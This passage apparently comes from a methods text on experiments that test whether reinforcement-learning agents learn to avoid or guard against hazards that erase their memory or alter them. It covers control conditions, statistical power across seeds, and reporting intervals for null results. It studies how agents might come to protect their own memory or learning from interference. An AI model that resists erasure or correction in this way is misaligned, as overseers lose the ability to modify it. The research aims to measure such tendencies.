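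Running the learning on a separate computer removes part of the problem, because the damage then reaches only the agent's working memory. The experimenter can then store the same information in two places. In one version, the agent memorizes a route and the hazard erases its memory. In the other, the route is on a sign that the agent can read from every cell, and the hazard paints over the sign. Either way, the agent loses the same directions at the same moment. If the agent protects the sign but not its memory, the difference can be interpreted in roughly the same way as the difference between whisky and ice.

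There is still no matching control condition for erasing the learner itself. Keeping the learner's records on another computer shows how much of the failure comes from lost evidence, but not whether an agent without such records also has a blind spot. The boundary swap can't be used either if the hazard scrambles the policy.

### When a gap of zero means something

An experiment that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one. Suppose five trained agents all avoid the whisky. If 45 percent of agents trained this way would drink it, all five would still avoid it about 5 percent of the time, so the result can't comfortably exclude even that rate. If 15 agents all avoid it, the same standard excludes rates above about 18 percent.

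Running more test rounds per agent doesn't solve this. An agent that has learned to avoid the flask will probably avoid it in all 1,000 rounds, so those rounds are little evidence of what another agent would learn from a different random seed. Tomaszewski therefore treats each seed as one observation, however many test rounds it includes.

Measuring an interaction takes still more data. Measuring a gap takes two groups of agents, but measuring how delay changes the gap takes four, and the random errors of all four add up. Estimating the change as precisely as the gap takes twice as many agents in each group, or four times as many in total. If the change is half as large as the gap, estimating it with the same precision relative to its size takes 16 times as many in total.

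The remedy is to decide beforehand what size of gap would matter and report an interval for the gap, not just the absence of a significant difference. In Tomaszewski's work, a repair method based on learned predictions kept damaged networks 0.547 percentage points more accurate than direct search did on one set of images. On a harder set, with 82 seeds, the advantage was 0.033 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.314 to 0.371. This null result is useful because it excludes a benefit as large as the first one, though not a benefit of 0.3 points. In the corridor, an experimenter who cares about gaps of 10 points or more could report no important gap if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10 and the Q-learner in the same experiment shows the expected large gap.
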